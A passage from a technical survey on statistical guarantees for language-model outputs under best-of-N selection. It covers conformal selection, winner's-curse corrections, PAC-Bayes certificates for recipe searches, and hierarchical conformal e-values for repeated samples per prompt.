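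| Conformal selection, exchangeable data (*Conformal Alignment*) | Each new item is exchangeable with the calibration items, given the other new items; scores are bounded and have no ties | Generator, verifier and standard for a right answer | FDR |
| Threshold certificate (Angelopoulos and colleagues) | Calibration items are independent draws from the distribution of future items | Verifier and finite list of thresholds; for fixed-sequence testing, also their order | Selective error, except with probability $\delta$ |
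| E-BH with conformal e-values (Bai and Jin) | Graded and new items are exchangeable; losses lie between 0 and 1 | Generator, verifier and loss function | Expected average loss per release |

Exchangeability is easier to arrange than independence. A team with a fixed pool of 10,000 prompts can grade a random sample and treat the rest as the batch. Sampling without replacement makes the items slightly dependent, but they remain exchangeable, so conformal selection applies exactly. The binomial test needs independent draws, so it does not strictly apply.

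For conformal selection, the condition on each new item also has to hold "given the other new items". Random sampling of prompts ensures this when there is one answer per prompt. The condition fails when a batch contains several answers to the same prompt, because those answers resemble each other more than they resemble any calibration answer. Threshold certificates have the same problem when the calibration data contain several answers to one problem, since these provide less evidence than the same number of independent answers. *When to Forget* avoids this by treating each task and all the runs used to measure it as a single independent unit.

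In practice, the easiest assumption to break is that the verifier does not depend on the calibration data. A team might try five verifiers, run conformal selection with each and keep the one that releases the most answers. As Bai and Jin (2024) explain in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, this choice depends on the graded and new answers in different ways, so the new answer's score is no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores and the p-values are no longer valid. The positive dependence that Benjamini–Hochberg relies on may also be lost. In their experiments, the FDR far exceeded its target.

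The simplest remedy is to choose the verifier on a separate set of graded answers, but that uses up labels. Bai and Jin's method reuses the data instead. For each new answer, swapping it with any calibration answer must leave the verifier unchanged. One version trains the verifier on all the calibration and new answers, with the new answers' unknown grades set to "wrong". This can distort the dependence between p-values, so the method also calculates a separate release threshold for each new answer. The full version can require one round of training for every calibration answer and every new one.

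*ACS* lets the team change the ranking during selection. It removes answers from the bottom of the ranking, as in conformal selection above, and reveals each removed answer's grade, if it has one. The team can use the removed answers and their revealed grades to retrain the verifier and reorder the remaining answers. The team can also ask experts to grade new answers that have already been removed. The FDR bound still holds because the order of the remaining answers never depends on grades that are still hidden.

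All of these methods assume that future prompts resemble the graded ones. Bai and Jin's 2026 paper relaxes this assumption for cases where the mix of prompts changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given prompt stays the same. The method weights each calibration answer by how much more common its kind of prompt is among the new ones. If those weights are known, the bound on average loss still holds exactly. If the team has to estimate them, the bound holds only in the limit of large samples, provided the estimates converge to the true weights.

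## Theorems for the single winner

Conformal selection and threshold certificates start from one answer per prompt. A best-of-N system has already chosen that answer over N − 1 others, partly by luck. The simplest valid way to account for this is to include the whole selection process in the test.

### Calibrating on winners

Suppose a team runs its complete best-of-N procedure on each of n calibration prompts and grades only the n winners. If the prompts are independent draws from the population the system will serve, each winner is wrong with the same probability as a future winner, so a Clopper–Pearson limit on the error rate is valid. The limit needs no correction for N because it uses only the winners' grades, not their scores, which selection inflates.

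If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 right winners in a row would be $0.95^{59}$, or 4.85%. So if the team finds no wrong winners in 59 prompts, it can be 95% confident that at most 5% of winners are wrong. If one winner is wrong, the team needs 93 prompts for the same bound, and if two are wrong, it needs 124. A bound of 1% takes 299 prompts with no errors. The team has to fix the number of prompts in advance, because planning for 59, seeing an error and carrying on to 93 would give a bad system two chances to pass.

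The bound holds only while N, the verifier and the prompt population stay the same. Raising N from 8 to 64 can make the winners worse, and grades collected at N = 8 would not show the decline. Changing the verifier or moving from homework questions to research problems also requires new grades.

Even if nothing changes, the bound is an average over prompts. A system might be wrong on 1% of easy prompts and 41% of hard ones. If nine prompts in ten are easy, its overall error is 5%, but someone with a hard question still faces a 41% chance of a wrong answer. Jin and Ren (2024) point out in *Confidence on the Focal* that no method with prediction intervals of finite length can give a guarantee for every possible prompt without assumptions about how the data arise.

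### When the system may withhold its answer

Many systems release the winner only if its score is high enough. For a single prompt, a low FDR then promises little, because withholding the answer counts as zero error:

$$\mathrm{FDR}=P(\text{released and wrong})=P(\text{released})\times\text{selective error}.$$

Jin and Ren make the same point about the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of selected items whose prediction sets miss the true label. When there is only one new item, ordinary conformal prediction sets already control this rate under any selection rule.

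They aim instead for selection-conditional coverage. If $Y_j$ is the true label of new item $j$ and $C_j$ its prediction set, the requirement is

$$P(Y_j\in C_j\mid j\text{ selected})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

JOMI (joint Mondrian conformal inference) compares a selected item only with the calibration items that the selection rule would have chosen in its place. To find them, it swaps the selected item with each calibration item in turn and reruns the rule. If the rule now selects the calibration item, that item joins the reference set. For a fixed rule such as "score at least 0.8", the reference set is the calibration answers that score at least 0.8.

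Top-K selection is harder because whether an answer is selected depends on the other new answers. Suppose a team has best-of-N winners for 200 new prompts and forwards the ten with the highest scores. It also has 399 graded winners from calibration prompts. When labels are either "right" or "wrong", one version of JOMI works as follows.

1. Find the eleventh-highest score among the new answers and call it T. All ten selected answers score above T.
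2. Replace one of the ten with a calibration answer. If that answer scores above T, it takes the vacant place and the other nine stay. If it scores below T, the eleventh new answer moves up instead. The reference set is therefore the calibration answers that score above T, and it is the same for all ten. Say there are 19 of them.
3. For each selected answer, count the wrong reference answers that score at least as high, add 1, and divide by 20, the size of the reference set plus 1.
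4. If the result is $\alpha$ or less, label the answer "right". Otherwise keep both labels, which leaves the question open.

If one of the 19 reference answers is wrong, every selected answer gets a value of at most 2/20, or 0.10. With $\alpha$ = 0.10, the team therefore labels all ten "right". A conformal p-value from the full calibration set would be at most 2/400, or 0.005. This p-value is much smaller because few calibration answers, right or wrong, score that high, which is not evidence that a high-scoring answer is right.

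The proof assumes that the selection rule ignores the order of the calibration items, and that these items are exchangeable with the new item given the other new items. Suppose we know the n + 1 values but not which one belongs to the new item. Each value that would have led to selection is then equally likely to be the new item's, so the new item's rank among them is uniform. As with conformal selection, the N candidates for one prompt do not meet the exchangeability condition. JOMI can therefore be used to choose among the winners of different prompts, but it must still be calibrated on winners.

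The main difficulty is the number of labels needed. With 19 reference answers, the smallest possible value is 1/20, so a 1% target can't be met. That target requires 99 reference answers, which means grading about 2,000 winners if one in twenty scores above T. More complex selection rules also take more computing time. For a rule that fills a fixed budget with the most promising items, JOMI may have to rerun the selection once for every pairing of a new item with a calibration item.

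JOMI's guarantee holds even when every answer is wrong, because the method can give an answer both labels, "right" and "wrong". If the team then publishes only the answers labelled "right" alone, it makes a second selection, and the 10% guarantee no longer applies to the published answers. The team could treat both steps as one selection rule and run JOMI again, but some of the published answers might then get both labels.

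### Correcting the winner's measured score

Statisticians have also developed corrections for the winner's curse. These suit recipes, because a recipe's accuracy on graded questions is an unbiased estimate of its true accuracy. They do not suit verifier scores, because they correct only for luck and would not remove a consistent error, such as a reward model overrating confident wrong answers.

In the earlier example of ten recipes that are each about 70% accurate on 500 questions, the usual 95% interval for one recipe is its score ± 4.0 points. A Bonferroni correction widens this to ± 5.8 points. All ten intervals are then correct together with probability at least 95%, so the winner's interval is also correct with at least that probability, no matter how the team chose the winner or how the errors depend on each other.

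The correction is larger than necessary if some recipes had no realistic chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, developed a "zoom correction" that assigns almost all of the allowed error probability to the recipes that could plausibly have won. If seven of the ten recipes trail the winner by 30 points, the lower limit moves from 5.8 to 4.9 points below the winner's score, nearly the same as with a Bonferroni correction for three recipes. But the simple version doesn't raise the lower limit unless some recipe trails by more than 23 points, four times the Bonferroni margin, and developers rarely compare recipes that far apart.

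Another approach is to condition on the selection. In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017) give the example of researchers who measure many effects, each with a standard error of 1, and test only those with an estimate above 1 or below −1. If an effect is zero, its estimate has a 5% chance of falling beyond ±1.96. But the researchers test only 32% of such effects, so they get false alarms on 16% of the zero effects they test. Raising the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.41 brings this rate back to 5%.

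For a winner, the condition is that it beat all the others, which makes close contests very hard to interpret. If the winner leads narrowly, its score is just above the lowest value that would have won, and a much worse recipe that won by luck would usually score about the same. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that the resulting intervals have infinite expected length. A hybrid with simultaneous intervals avoids this, but it assumes normal errors with a covariance that is known or easy to estimate.

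Conditioning also requires a precise description of the selection rule. *Sampling models for selective inference* (García Rasines and Young, 2025) restricts its theory to cases where the rule is known almost exactly, and calls inference ill-posed when the rule is fully unknown. A developer who tried some prompts, looked at the results and dropped the ones that felt wrong cannot describe the rule that precisely.

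Data splitting doesn't require a description of the selection rule. The team picks a recipe on 250 questions and measures it on the other 250, where the ordinary interval is ± 5.7 points. With ten recipes, this is about as wide as the Bonferroni interval, and the team has chosen its recipe using only half the questions. With hundreds of recipes, splitting gives the narrower interval. Fithian and colleagues show that splitting still wastes information, because it discards the whole first half when only the information about which recipe won needs to be discounted. Their alternative, data carving, uses the remaining information from the first half, but it requires a known selection rule.

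Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, get narrower intervals by making the choice less sensitive to the data. Roughly, a choice is $\eta$-stable if a rule that doesn't use the data can match its probability of picking each recipe to within a factor of $e^{\eta}$. An interval that fails with probability $\alpha e^{-\eta}$ for a fixed recipe then fails with probability at most $\alpha$ for the chosen one.

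To make its choice stable, the team adds random noise to every score before picking the highest. For 100 recipes with independent errors and the same standard error as before, the Bonferroni interval is ± 7.1 points. Zrnic and Jordan's formula gives ± 5.3 points for $\eta$ = 1 if half of the failure probability goes to the stability argument, as in their illustration. But the noise then averages 15 points in absolute size, so recipes that differ by a few points would have almost the same chance of winning, and the team would get a narrower interval but a worse recipe.

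Some methods only try to remove the average bias and don't guarantee a bound in finite samples. Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a smaller random set of tasks from a leaderboard, re-rank all models on it, and record how much the new leader's score on that set exceeds its score on all tasks. Their correction is the average excess, rescaled. To test it, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Their proof applies to large samples and assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability.

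Berman and colleagues compared such corrections in simulated experiments and found no overall best method. When the options were similar, cross-fitting, which repeatedly selects on one part of the data and estimates on another, gave the least biased estimate of the winner's true score. When the options differed widely, the uncorrected score did best. For deciding which option to deploy, they recommend the uncorrected scores in all cases.

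### Certifying the recipe that won

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, measured how often ordinary error bars fail for the winner of a recipe search. They ran gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Their 25 recipes differed in prompt template, temperature (the randomness of sampling) and number of samples, among other things. In each of 3,000 trials, they drew 150 graded problems, picked the recipe with the fewest errors and calculated a 95% upper limit on its error rate as if it had been the only recipe. In 22.5% of trials, the recipe's error rate on the remaining problems was above that limit. When they fixed the recipe beforehand, the same kind of limit failed in about 5% of trials. With four or five recipes to choose from, it failed in 8% to 9%.

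Their remedy belongs to a family of results called PAC-Bayes bounds. Before looking at any calibration data, the team gives each recipe $a$ a weight $P(a)$, with weights that add up to 1. Let $\hat L_n(a)$ be the recipe's error rate on the first $n$ calibration problems and $L(a)$ its true error rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every recipe and every $n$ at once:

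$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_n(a)\,\|\,L(a)\big)\le\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(a)}+\log\frac{2\sqrt n\,n(n+1)}{\delta}}{n}.$$

Here $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ measures how badly a true rate $p$ fits an observed rate $q$. The certificate is the largest $L(a)$ that satisfies the inequality. The team may compare recipes as often as it likes, stop grading at any time and deploy any recipe on the list. If it gave $M$ recipes equal weights, choosing among them adds the term $\log M$.

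In one experiment, Li and Long chose among four recipes that took the most common answer from 1, 3, 5 or 9 samples. The best had an error rate of 3.9% on 659 GSM8K problems. The bound's numerator is 21.3, the sum of log 4 = 1.4 for the choice of recipe, 3.0 for a failure probability of 5%, and 16.9 for the freedom to stop at any time and for slack in the proof. Dividing 21.3 by 659 gives 0.032, which allows an error rate of at most 10.9%. The recipe's error rate was also 3.9% on the other half of GSM8K.

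The certificate is therefore much looser than necessary, and the search over recipes is not the main reason. Li and Long also tried a Bonferroni correction over four separate confidence sequences, which are limits that hold at all sample sizes at once. This correction gave 6.7% while allowing the same freedom to choose and to stop. A team that fixes the sample size in advance can use a Clopper–Pearson limit at level 0.05/4, which gives about 6%.

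| Model and problems | Recipes | Graded problems | Error on graded problems | Error on held-out problems | PAC-Bayes certificate | Bonferroni over confidence sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 4 | 659 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7 | 659 | 6.2% | 7.3% | 14.4% | 9.8% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 4 | 250 | 28.0% | 29.6% | 47.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 4 | 250 | 30.0% | 26.8% | 49.1% | 38.2% |

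Qwen2.5-7B is an open-weight model, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. Across 12,000 random splits in four such recipe searches, the PAC-Bayes certificate never fell below the held-out error. A 95% bound can fail in up to 5% of cases, so the absence of failures is another sign that the certificate is conservative.

Choosing among more recipes requires only slightly more graded problems. Suppose a recipe's true error is 2% and the team wants a certificate of at most 4%. By Li and Long's formula, the team needs 4,076 graded problems if it chose among 4 recipes and 4,388 if it chose among 24. Certifying low error rates requires many more graded problems than certifying high ones. For a true error of 10% and a certificate of 20%, 571 are enough with 4 recipes.

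Could a cleverer method avoid paying log M altogether? Li and Long prove that none can in the worst case. They consider M independent recipes that are all wrong half of the time. The luckiest of them has an observed error well below 50%, and any valid upper bound still has to reach 50%. For every $\eta$ up to 1/2, with probability at least $1-\delta-\eta$, a valid bound $U$ for the winner $\hat a$ must satisfy

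$$n\,\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_n(\hat a)\,\|\,U\big)\ge\log M-\tfrac12\log n-\log\big(4\sqrt2\log(1/\eta)\big).$$

The result applies even to methods that examine every recipe's results jointly. But with 500 graded problems and $\eta$ = 0.05, the subtracted terms keep the right-hand side negative until M reaches about 380, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound for a search over 25 recipes. Real recipes also differ in quality and often share samples, so luck has less effect than it would with independent coin flips.

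A second theorem covers certificates that use only a recipe's own results. These certificates share a limited budget, so a tighter bound for some recipes means a looser one for others. Teams therefore have a reason to give more weight to the recipes they expect to deploy. Li and Long gave half of the total weight to a family of default recipes, then added experimental recipes, which raised the number of recipes from 337 to 2,787. The certificate for the best default recipe stayed at 19.9%. With equal weights, it would have risen from 20.3% to 21.2%.

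Showing that one recipe beats another takes far fewer labels than certifying each one tightly enough to tell them apart. Both recipes are tested on the same problems, so only the problems on which they disagree affect the comparison. On GSM8K, Li and Long needed 935 problems to show that nine samples beat one for Qwen2.5-7B. With separate certificates, they would have needed about 21,000 problems before the two stopped overlapping.

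All this assumes that the team can list or weight its recipes before seeing the data. Automated prompt search breaks that assumption because it writes new recipes in response to earlier results. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) freeze a shortlist after the search ends and bring in questions that the search never used. They repeatedly split these questions into two parts, weight the shortlisted recipes by their scores on one part and evaluate the weighted mixture on the other. In large samples, this gives valid confidence intervals for the mixture.

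The theory requires the mixture's weights to change smoothly with the scores, so it does not cover picking the single top scorer without further assumptions. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set the weights in proportion to $e^{\text{accuracy}}$. A recipe with 80% accuracy then gets only 1.1 times the weight of one with 70%, so the reported number is close to the average of the shortlist. A team that will deploy the top recipe can instead test the shortlist on the unused questions with a Bonferroni correction.

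### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Self-improvement loops make the problem worse because they select repeatedly on the same items. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the model proposed four rewrites of its instruction in each generation. The first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

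When most proposals are harmful, a positive measured gain is weak evidence of progress. A single rewrite that lowers true accuracy by one standard error of the measurement still looks better than the current instruction 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain overstates the true change by 1.5 standard errors on average, although the measurement is unbiased over all cases.

Established prompt optimisers have the same problem. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, which rewrites instructions after reflecting on failures, with 16 validation items. On TREC, a question-classification task, the reported gain on the validation items was 38.8 points, while the real gain, measured on 600 held-out items, was 19.2. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' requests, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2 points. When GEPA started from its own best program, the reported gain was 25 points on each task, but the real gains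 were 1.6 and 4.1. With 256 validation items and the original starting point, reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

Stricter rules for accepting rewrites did not help. When Hu and Tang chose a rewrite on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half, the final instructions were on average 1.6 points less accurate than with the plain keep-if-better rule, a difference within the noise. A conventional significance test at the 5% level lowered accuracy on TREC by 7 and 12 points for two model sizes, because it rejected too many real improvements. The plain rule may have done comparatively well because a current instruction that scored high by luck is hard to beat, which already limits how many rewrites the loop accepts.

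A PAC-Bayes bound can cover such a loop in principle. In Hu and Tang's main study, the model saw examples of failures from a separate pool, so the selection items influenced the loop only through the choice, in each generation, to adopt one of the four rewrites or none. If the random seeds are fixed in advance, 20 generations can lead to at most $5^{20}$ final instructions, or about 95 trillion, which makes log M about 32. For a final instruction with an error rate of 20% on 256 selection items, the bound on the true error rate is about 45%, even in the tighter version for a sample size fixed in advance. The bound is this loose because it must also cover much unluckier selections than those in the experiments, where scores on 256 reused items were only 1 to 5 points too high.

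Testing on fresh items is a remedy that takes fewer evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is still as large as a typical gain, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. The items also stay fresh only as long as nobody uses the result to decide which instruction to keep.

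## Theorems for several samples from the same prompt

Calibrating on winners uses one graded answer per prompt. A best-of-16 system produces 15 other answers to each prompt, which a team may want to use as calibration data or as additional candidates for release. For example, a chemist may want every promising molecule a model proposes for a target, not only the top one. The theorems so far do not cover either use, because answers to one prompt resemble each other more than they resemble answers to other prompts.

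### A model of repeated sampling

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a simple model of this resemblance. Each prompt has its own success probability $\theta$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts. Given the prompt, samples are independent and each succeeds with probability $\theta$. The independence assumption is reasonable when a system sends the same prompt several times with the same settings, since no run has access to the others. Zhou and colleagues warn that it fails if the provider reuses stored results or changes its servers during the experiment.

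Across prompts, the samples are correlated because they share the prompt's difficulty. One right answer suggests an easy prompt, which makes a second right answer more likely. The correlation between two answers to the same prompt is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

Suppose a model always solves a quarter of the prompts, never solves another quarter, and has an even chance of solving each of the rest. Then $\rho$ = 0.5. A single answer is right half the time, but after one right answer, the chance that the next answer to the same prompt is right rises to 75%.

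In many systems, the answers depend on each other even after conditioning on the prompt. In revision, the model reads its earlier answer before writing the next one. In tree search, several answers continue the same partial solution, so an error in the shared part makes them all wrong, even on an easy prompt. Agents with a shared memory can pass a false lemma from one attempt to another.

If a team grades 64 independent samples per prompt, it can reuse those grades to study best-of-N for every smaller N. The first eight samples, for example, are a fair run of best-of-8. A search with a budget of eight would need its own grades, because its answers may differ from the first eight answers of a search with a budget of 64.

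### A thousand answers worth twenty

Suppose a team grades 100 answers to each of 10 prompts and treats them as 1,000 independent answers. With k answers per prompt, the variance of the measured error rate is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect,

$$1+(k-1)\rho.$$

For k = 100 answers per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ = 0.5, the design effect $1 + (k-1)\rho$ is 50.5, so the 1,000 answers are about as informative as 20 independent ones. Sampling more answers from the same prompts would hardly help, because a prompt never provides more information than $1/\rho$ independent answers, which is two here. Lower correlations also reduce the effective sample size. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 20 responses per prompt with a correlation of 0.258 made 2,400 responses as informative as 407 independent ones. The same limit applies to repeated ratings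 by a judge model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item were as informative as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats putting the effective number into the Clopper–Pearson formula as a first-order heuristic, because the design effect describes only the variance and the formula depends on the whole distribution. It recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the prompts' success probabilities follow a beta distribution. That model is better founded, but it adds an assumption about how difficulty varies.

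Without such an assumption, the valid limit depends only on the number of prompts. Suppose all 1,000 answers to the ten prompts are right. The pooled calculation gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate. But if the model always failed on a quarter of all prompts, a random sample of ten would still include none of those prompts with probability $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%. This is more than 5%, so the data cannot rule out an error rate of 25% with 95% confidence. The valid limit is 25.9%, the same as for one right answer to each of ten prompts.

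Pooling distorts conformal p-values in the same way. Suppose the 1,000 graded answers come from 10 prompts and are all wrong, and the verifier gives nearly the same score to all answers to one prompt. A wrong answer to a new prompt then outscores all 1,000 whenever its prompt ranks first among the 11, which happens 9% of the time. Its pooled p-value would be only 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. In a simulation in *Conformal Selection for Hierarchical Streaming Data* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the Benjamini–Hochberg rule with pooled calibration data exceeded its FDR target.

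The right correction also depends on whether the team wants to estimate accuracy on new problems or on the ones it tested. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, where the correlations lay between 0.59 and 0.95. Pooled confidence intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for accuracy on new problems. They were about twice as wide as necessary for accuracy on the same 99 problems, where differences in difficulty add no uncertainty. A certificate for future prompts concerns new problems, so it needs the wider interval.

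Reports sometimes mix the two units. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a test from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted four cases as harmful. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of harmful responses among all 1,640 cannot be calculated, because the card counts only prompts.

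### Hierarchical exchangeability

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) defines a form of exchangeability for grouped data, in which the groups are exchangeable and so are the items within each group. Here a group is a prompt with all its answers. Reordering the prompts, or the answers to one prompt, doesn't change the joint distribution, but moving an answer from one prompt to another may change it.

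Random prompts with independent samples meet this condition. A tree search can also meet it if it always returns the same number of answers and the team runs it the same way on graded and new prompts and shuffles the answers to each prompt. But if an agent solves the calibration prompts with an empty memory and then uses lessons from them on the new prompts, the two sets are no longer exchangeable. Freezing the memory before calibration avoids this.

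Under hierarchical exchangeability, the team can easily compute a valid p-value for one new answer by drawing one graded answer at random from each of the n calibration prompts and ranking the new answer among them. The p-value is valid because these n + 1 answers are exchangeable in the ordinary sense. The difficulty comes when several answers to the same new prompt enter the Benjamini–Hochberg rule together.

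Suppose a batch contains two wrong answers to one prompt, the target is $\alpha$ = 0.10, and the calibration set is very large. The rule releases both answers if both p-values are at most 0.10. Otherwise, it releases an answer only if its p-value is at most 0.05. Suppose also that on 5% of prompts, the verifier gives both answers p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. On the other 95%, each answer independently has a 5.3% chance of a p-value below 0.05 and otherwise gets one above 0.10. Over all prompts, each p-value is at most 0.05 with probability 5% and at most 0.10 with probability 10%, as it should be. But the rule releases wrong answers on every prompt of the first kind and on 10.2% of the others, so the FDR is 14.7%.

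The violation arises because a middling p-value leads to a release only if another answer has a low p-value, which is always the case on the first kind of prompt. In *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, Lee and Ren (2026) simulated another artificial example with two answers per prompt and 100 calibration prompts. With targets of 10%, 20% and 30%, the FDR was 12.1%, 26.0% and 40.1%.

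### Evidence from other prompts only

Lee and Ren replace the p-values with e-values and then apply e-BH, which tolerates any dependence. Their first construction, the subsampling conformal e-value, also draws one graded answer at random from each calibration prompt. Let $W(t)$ be the number of drawn answers that are wrong and score above $t$. Let $R_{-j}(t)$ be the number of new answers scoring above $t$ that belong to prompts *other than* $j$. The cutoff $T_j$ for prompt $j$ is the lowest $t$ for which

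$$\frac{m}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1+W(t)}{\max(R_{-j}(t),1)}\le\tilde\alpha,$$

where m is the total number of new answers. The level $\tilde\alpha$ affects only how much the method releases, and Lee and Ren recommend $0.9\alpha$. The e-value of answer $i$ to prompt $j$, with score $s_{j,i}$, is

$$E_{j,i}=\frac{(n+1)\,\mathbf 1\{s_{j,i}>T_j\}}{1+W(T_j)},$$

or zero if no cutoff meets the condition.

Suppose there are 99 calibration prompts, five new prompts with four answers each (so m = 20), and $\alpha$ = 0.10. Five of the new answers outscore every wrong answer in the draw. Ten wrong answers in the draw outscore the other 15 new answers.

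If the five high-scoring answers belong to five different prompts, each has four supporters from other prompts. Each answer's estimate is then (20/100) × (1/4) = 0.05, which is below 0.09, so its e-value is 100. This exceeds the e-BH threshold for five releases, 20/(0.10 × 5) = 40, so e-BH releases all five.

Now suppose four of the five answer one prompt and the fifth answers another. The four have only one supporter outside their own prompt. The estimate is 0.20, and their e-values are zero. The fifth has an e-value of 100, but releasing a single answer requires 200, so the method releases none. The p-values are the same in both cases, and Benjamini–Hochberg would release five answers each time. Lee and Ren's method distinguishes the cases because four high scores on one prompt may all result from a single misleading feature of that prompt.

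The proof relies on excluding the prompt's own answers from the cutoff calculation. If they affected the cutoff, swapping the tested answer with a graded one would change it, because the graded answer does not come with those other answers. When they are excluded, the 1 in the denominator counts the tested answer whenever it is wrong and scores above $T_j$, and the equal-shares argument behind Bai and Jin's e-values applies.

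### Power against stability

Drawing one answer per prompt makes the result depend on the random draw. Suppose one calibration prompt has eight graded answers, two of which are wrong but have very high scores. The draw picks one of these two with probability 25%, and the prompt then adds 1 to W. Otherwise it adds nothing.

Lee and Ren's second construction, the hierarchical conformal e-value, avoids this by using all graded answers. An answer to a calibration prompt with $N_k$ answers gets weight $1/N_k$, so the prompt in the example always adds 0.25. Let $H(t)$ be the total weight of wrong calibration answers that score above $t$. The e-value is

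$$E_{j,i}=\frac{(n+1)\,\mathbf 1\{s_{j,i}>T_j^+\}}{1+H(T_j^-)}.$$

The method finds $T_j^+$ much as before, with H in place of W and m reduced by the number of answers to prompt $j$. It finds $T_j^-$ by leaving out the 1 in the numerator of the estimate, which gives an equal or lower cutoff. The method needs two cutoffs because the new prompt's weight of wrong answers is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1.

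The lower cutoff in the denominator reduces the e-values. If the weight of wrong answers is 1.5 above the upper cutoff and 2.5 above the lower one, the e-value for n = 99 is 100/3.5, or about 29. With the upper cutoff in both places, it would be 40. Under e-BH, the smaller e-value means 40% more answers must qualify together before any is released. The loss matters less when there are many calibration prompts and the weights are large.

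In Lee and Ren's simulations, both methods kept the FDR below its target, and subsampling released more of the good items. With 200 calibration groups, subsampling did almost as well as applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the corresponding p-values, a procedure that has no guarantee here. The share of false releases varied fairly little between random draws from the same data. Redrawing until the result looks good would void the guarantee, so users need to fix the random draw in advance.

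Averaging the e-values from many draws is also valid, but it often loses much of the power because each e-value is either zero or large. If an answer has an e-value of 100 in half of the draws and zero in the other half, its average is 50, which may be too low for release even though the answer would have been released in half of the individual draws.

The subsampling method also suits a team on a limited budget because it uses only one graded answer per calibration prompt. Lee and Ren note that power depends mostly on the number of groups, while the number of items per group mainly affects stability. Grading a second answer to an old prompt therefore helps much less than grading an answer to a new one.

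### When the number of samples depends on their quality

Both constructions assume that the number of answers to a prompt is independent of the answers themselves. Best-of-N with a fixed N satisfies this assumption, but many systems violate it by stopping early to save computation. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model works on several solutions in parallel and gives intermediate answers. The system stops as soon as the best answer's score exceeds a threshold, so prompts that quickly produce a high score end up with fewer answers.

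The error can be large. Suppose a system stops after one right answer on 95% of prompts. On the other 5%, it finds no convincing answer and gives up after 16 wrong ones. If the team draws one answer from each calibration prompt, 5% of the draws are wrong. With a target of 10% and a large calibration set, Lee and Ren's method would release every new answer. But 100 new prompts produce 95 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 46% of the released answers are wrong. Weighting all graded answers by $1/N_k$ also gives 5% and leads to the same result.

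Recent extensions relax the assumption only in part. Sun and colleagues allow the size of a group to depend on its contents when items arrive one at a time, but they require the order in which groups supply items to be independent of the data. A system that uses a score to decide whether to sample the same prompt again violates this condition too.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a new group has a fixed number of observations but the reference groups vary in size. This mismatch breaks the symmetry between groups even if size is unrelated to quality. The method picks a random reference group with more observations than the new group, assigns its size to the new group and removes the reference group from the calibration data. The method still assumes that group sizes carry no information about what the groups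 contain.

A verifier can also make scores depend on the number of answers in the set, N. Kim and colleagues' verifier scores each answer in light of all the others, so the same answer may get a different score in a set of 4 than in a set of 64. This is harmless if N is fixed and the team calibrates with the same N. But if N varies, even for reasons unrelated to quality, the scores vary with it and the assumption fails.

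Calibrating on only the winning answer from each prompt avoids these problems. The system can then stop early, revise or search in any way, as long as it follows the same rules on calibration prompts and new ones.

### Counting answers or counting prompts

Even with a fixed N, an FDR guarantee over all answers may not be what users need. Suppose e-BH releases nine right answers to each of two easy prompts and one wrong answer to each of two hard ones. Two of the 20 released answers (10%) are wrong. If the team then shows users only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, two of the four are wrong, because each easy prompt now contributes one right answer instead of nine.

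Lee and Ren test whether any of a prompt's answers is right by averaging the answers' e-values. Applying e-BH to prompts and answers together keeps the combined FDR at its target, but not necessarily the FDR among prompts alone. When only the prompts matter, they recommend treating each prompt's group of answers as a single observation and applying ordinary conformal selection. This is the case for best-of-N systems that show one answer per prompt, so those systems do not need hierarchical e-values.

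One answer per prompt is also close to the best use of a grading budget unless new prompts are expensive. With $\rho$ = 0.5, grading one answer to each of 1,000 prompts gives 1,000 independent grades. Grading ten answers to each of 100 prompts gives the equivalent of 182. Zhou and colleagues derive the most precise number of answers per prompt for a fixed budget. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and each answer costs $c_g$, it is

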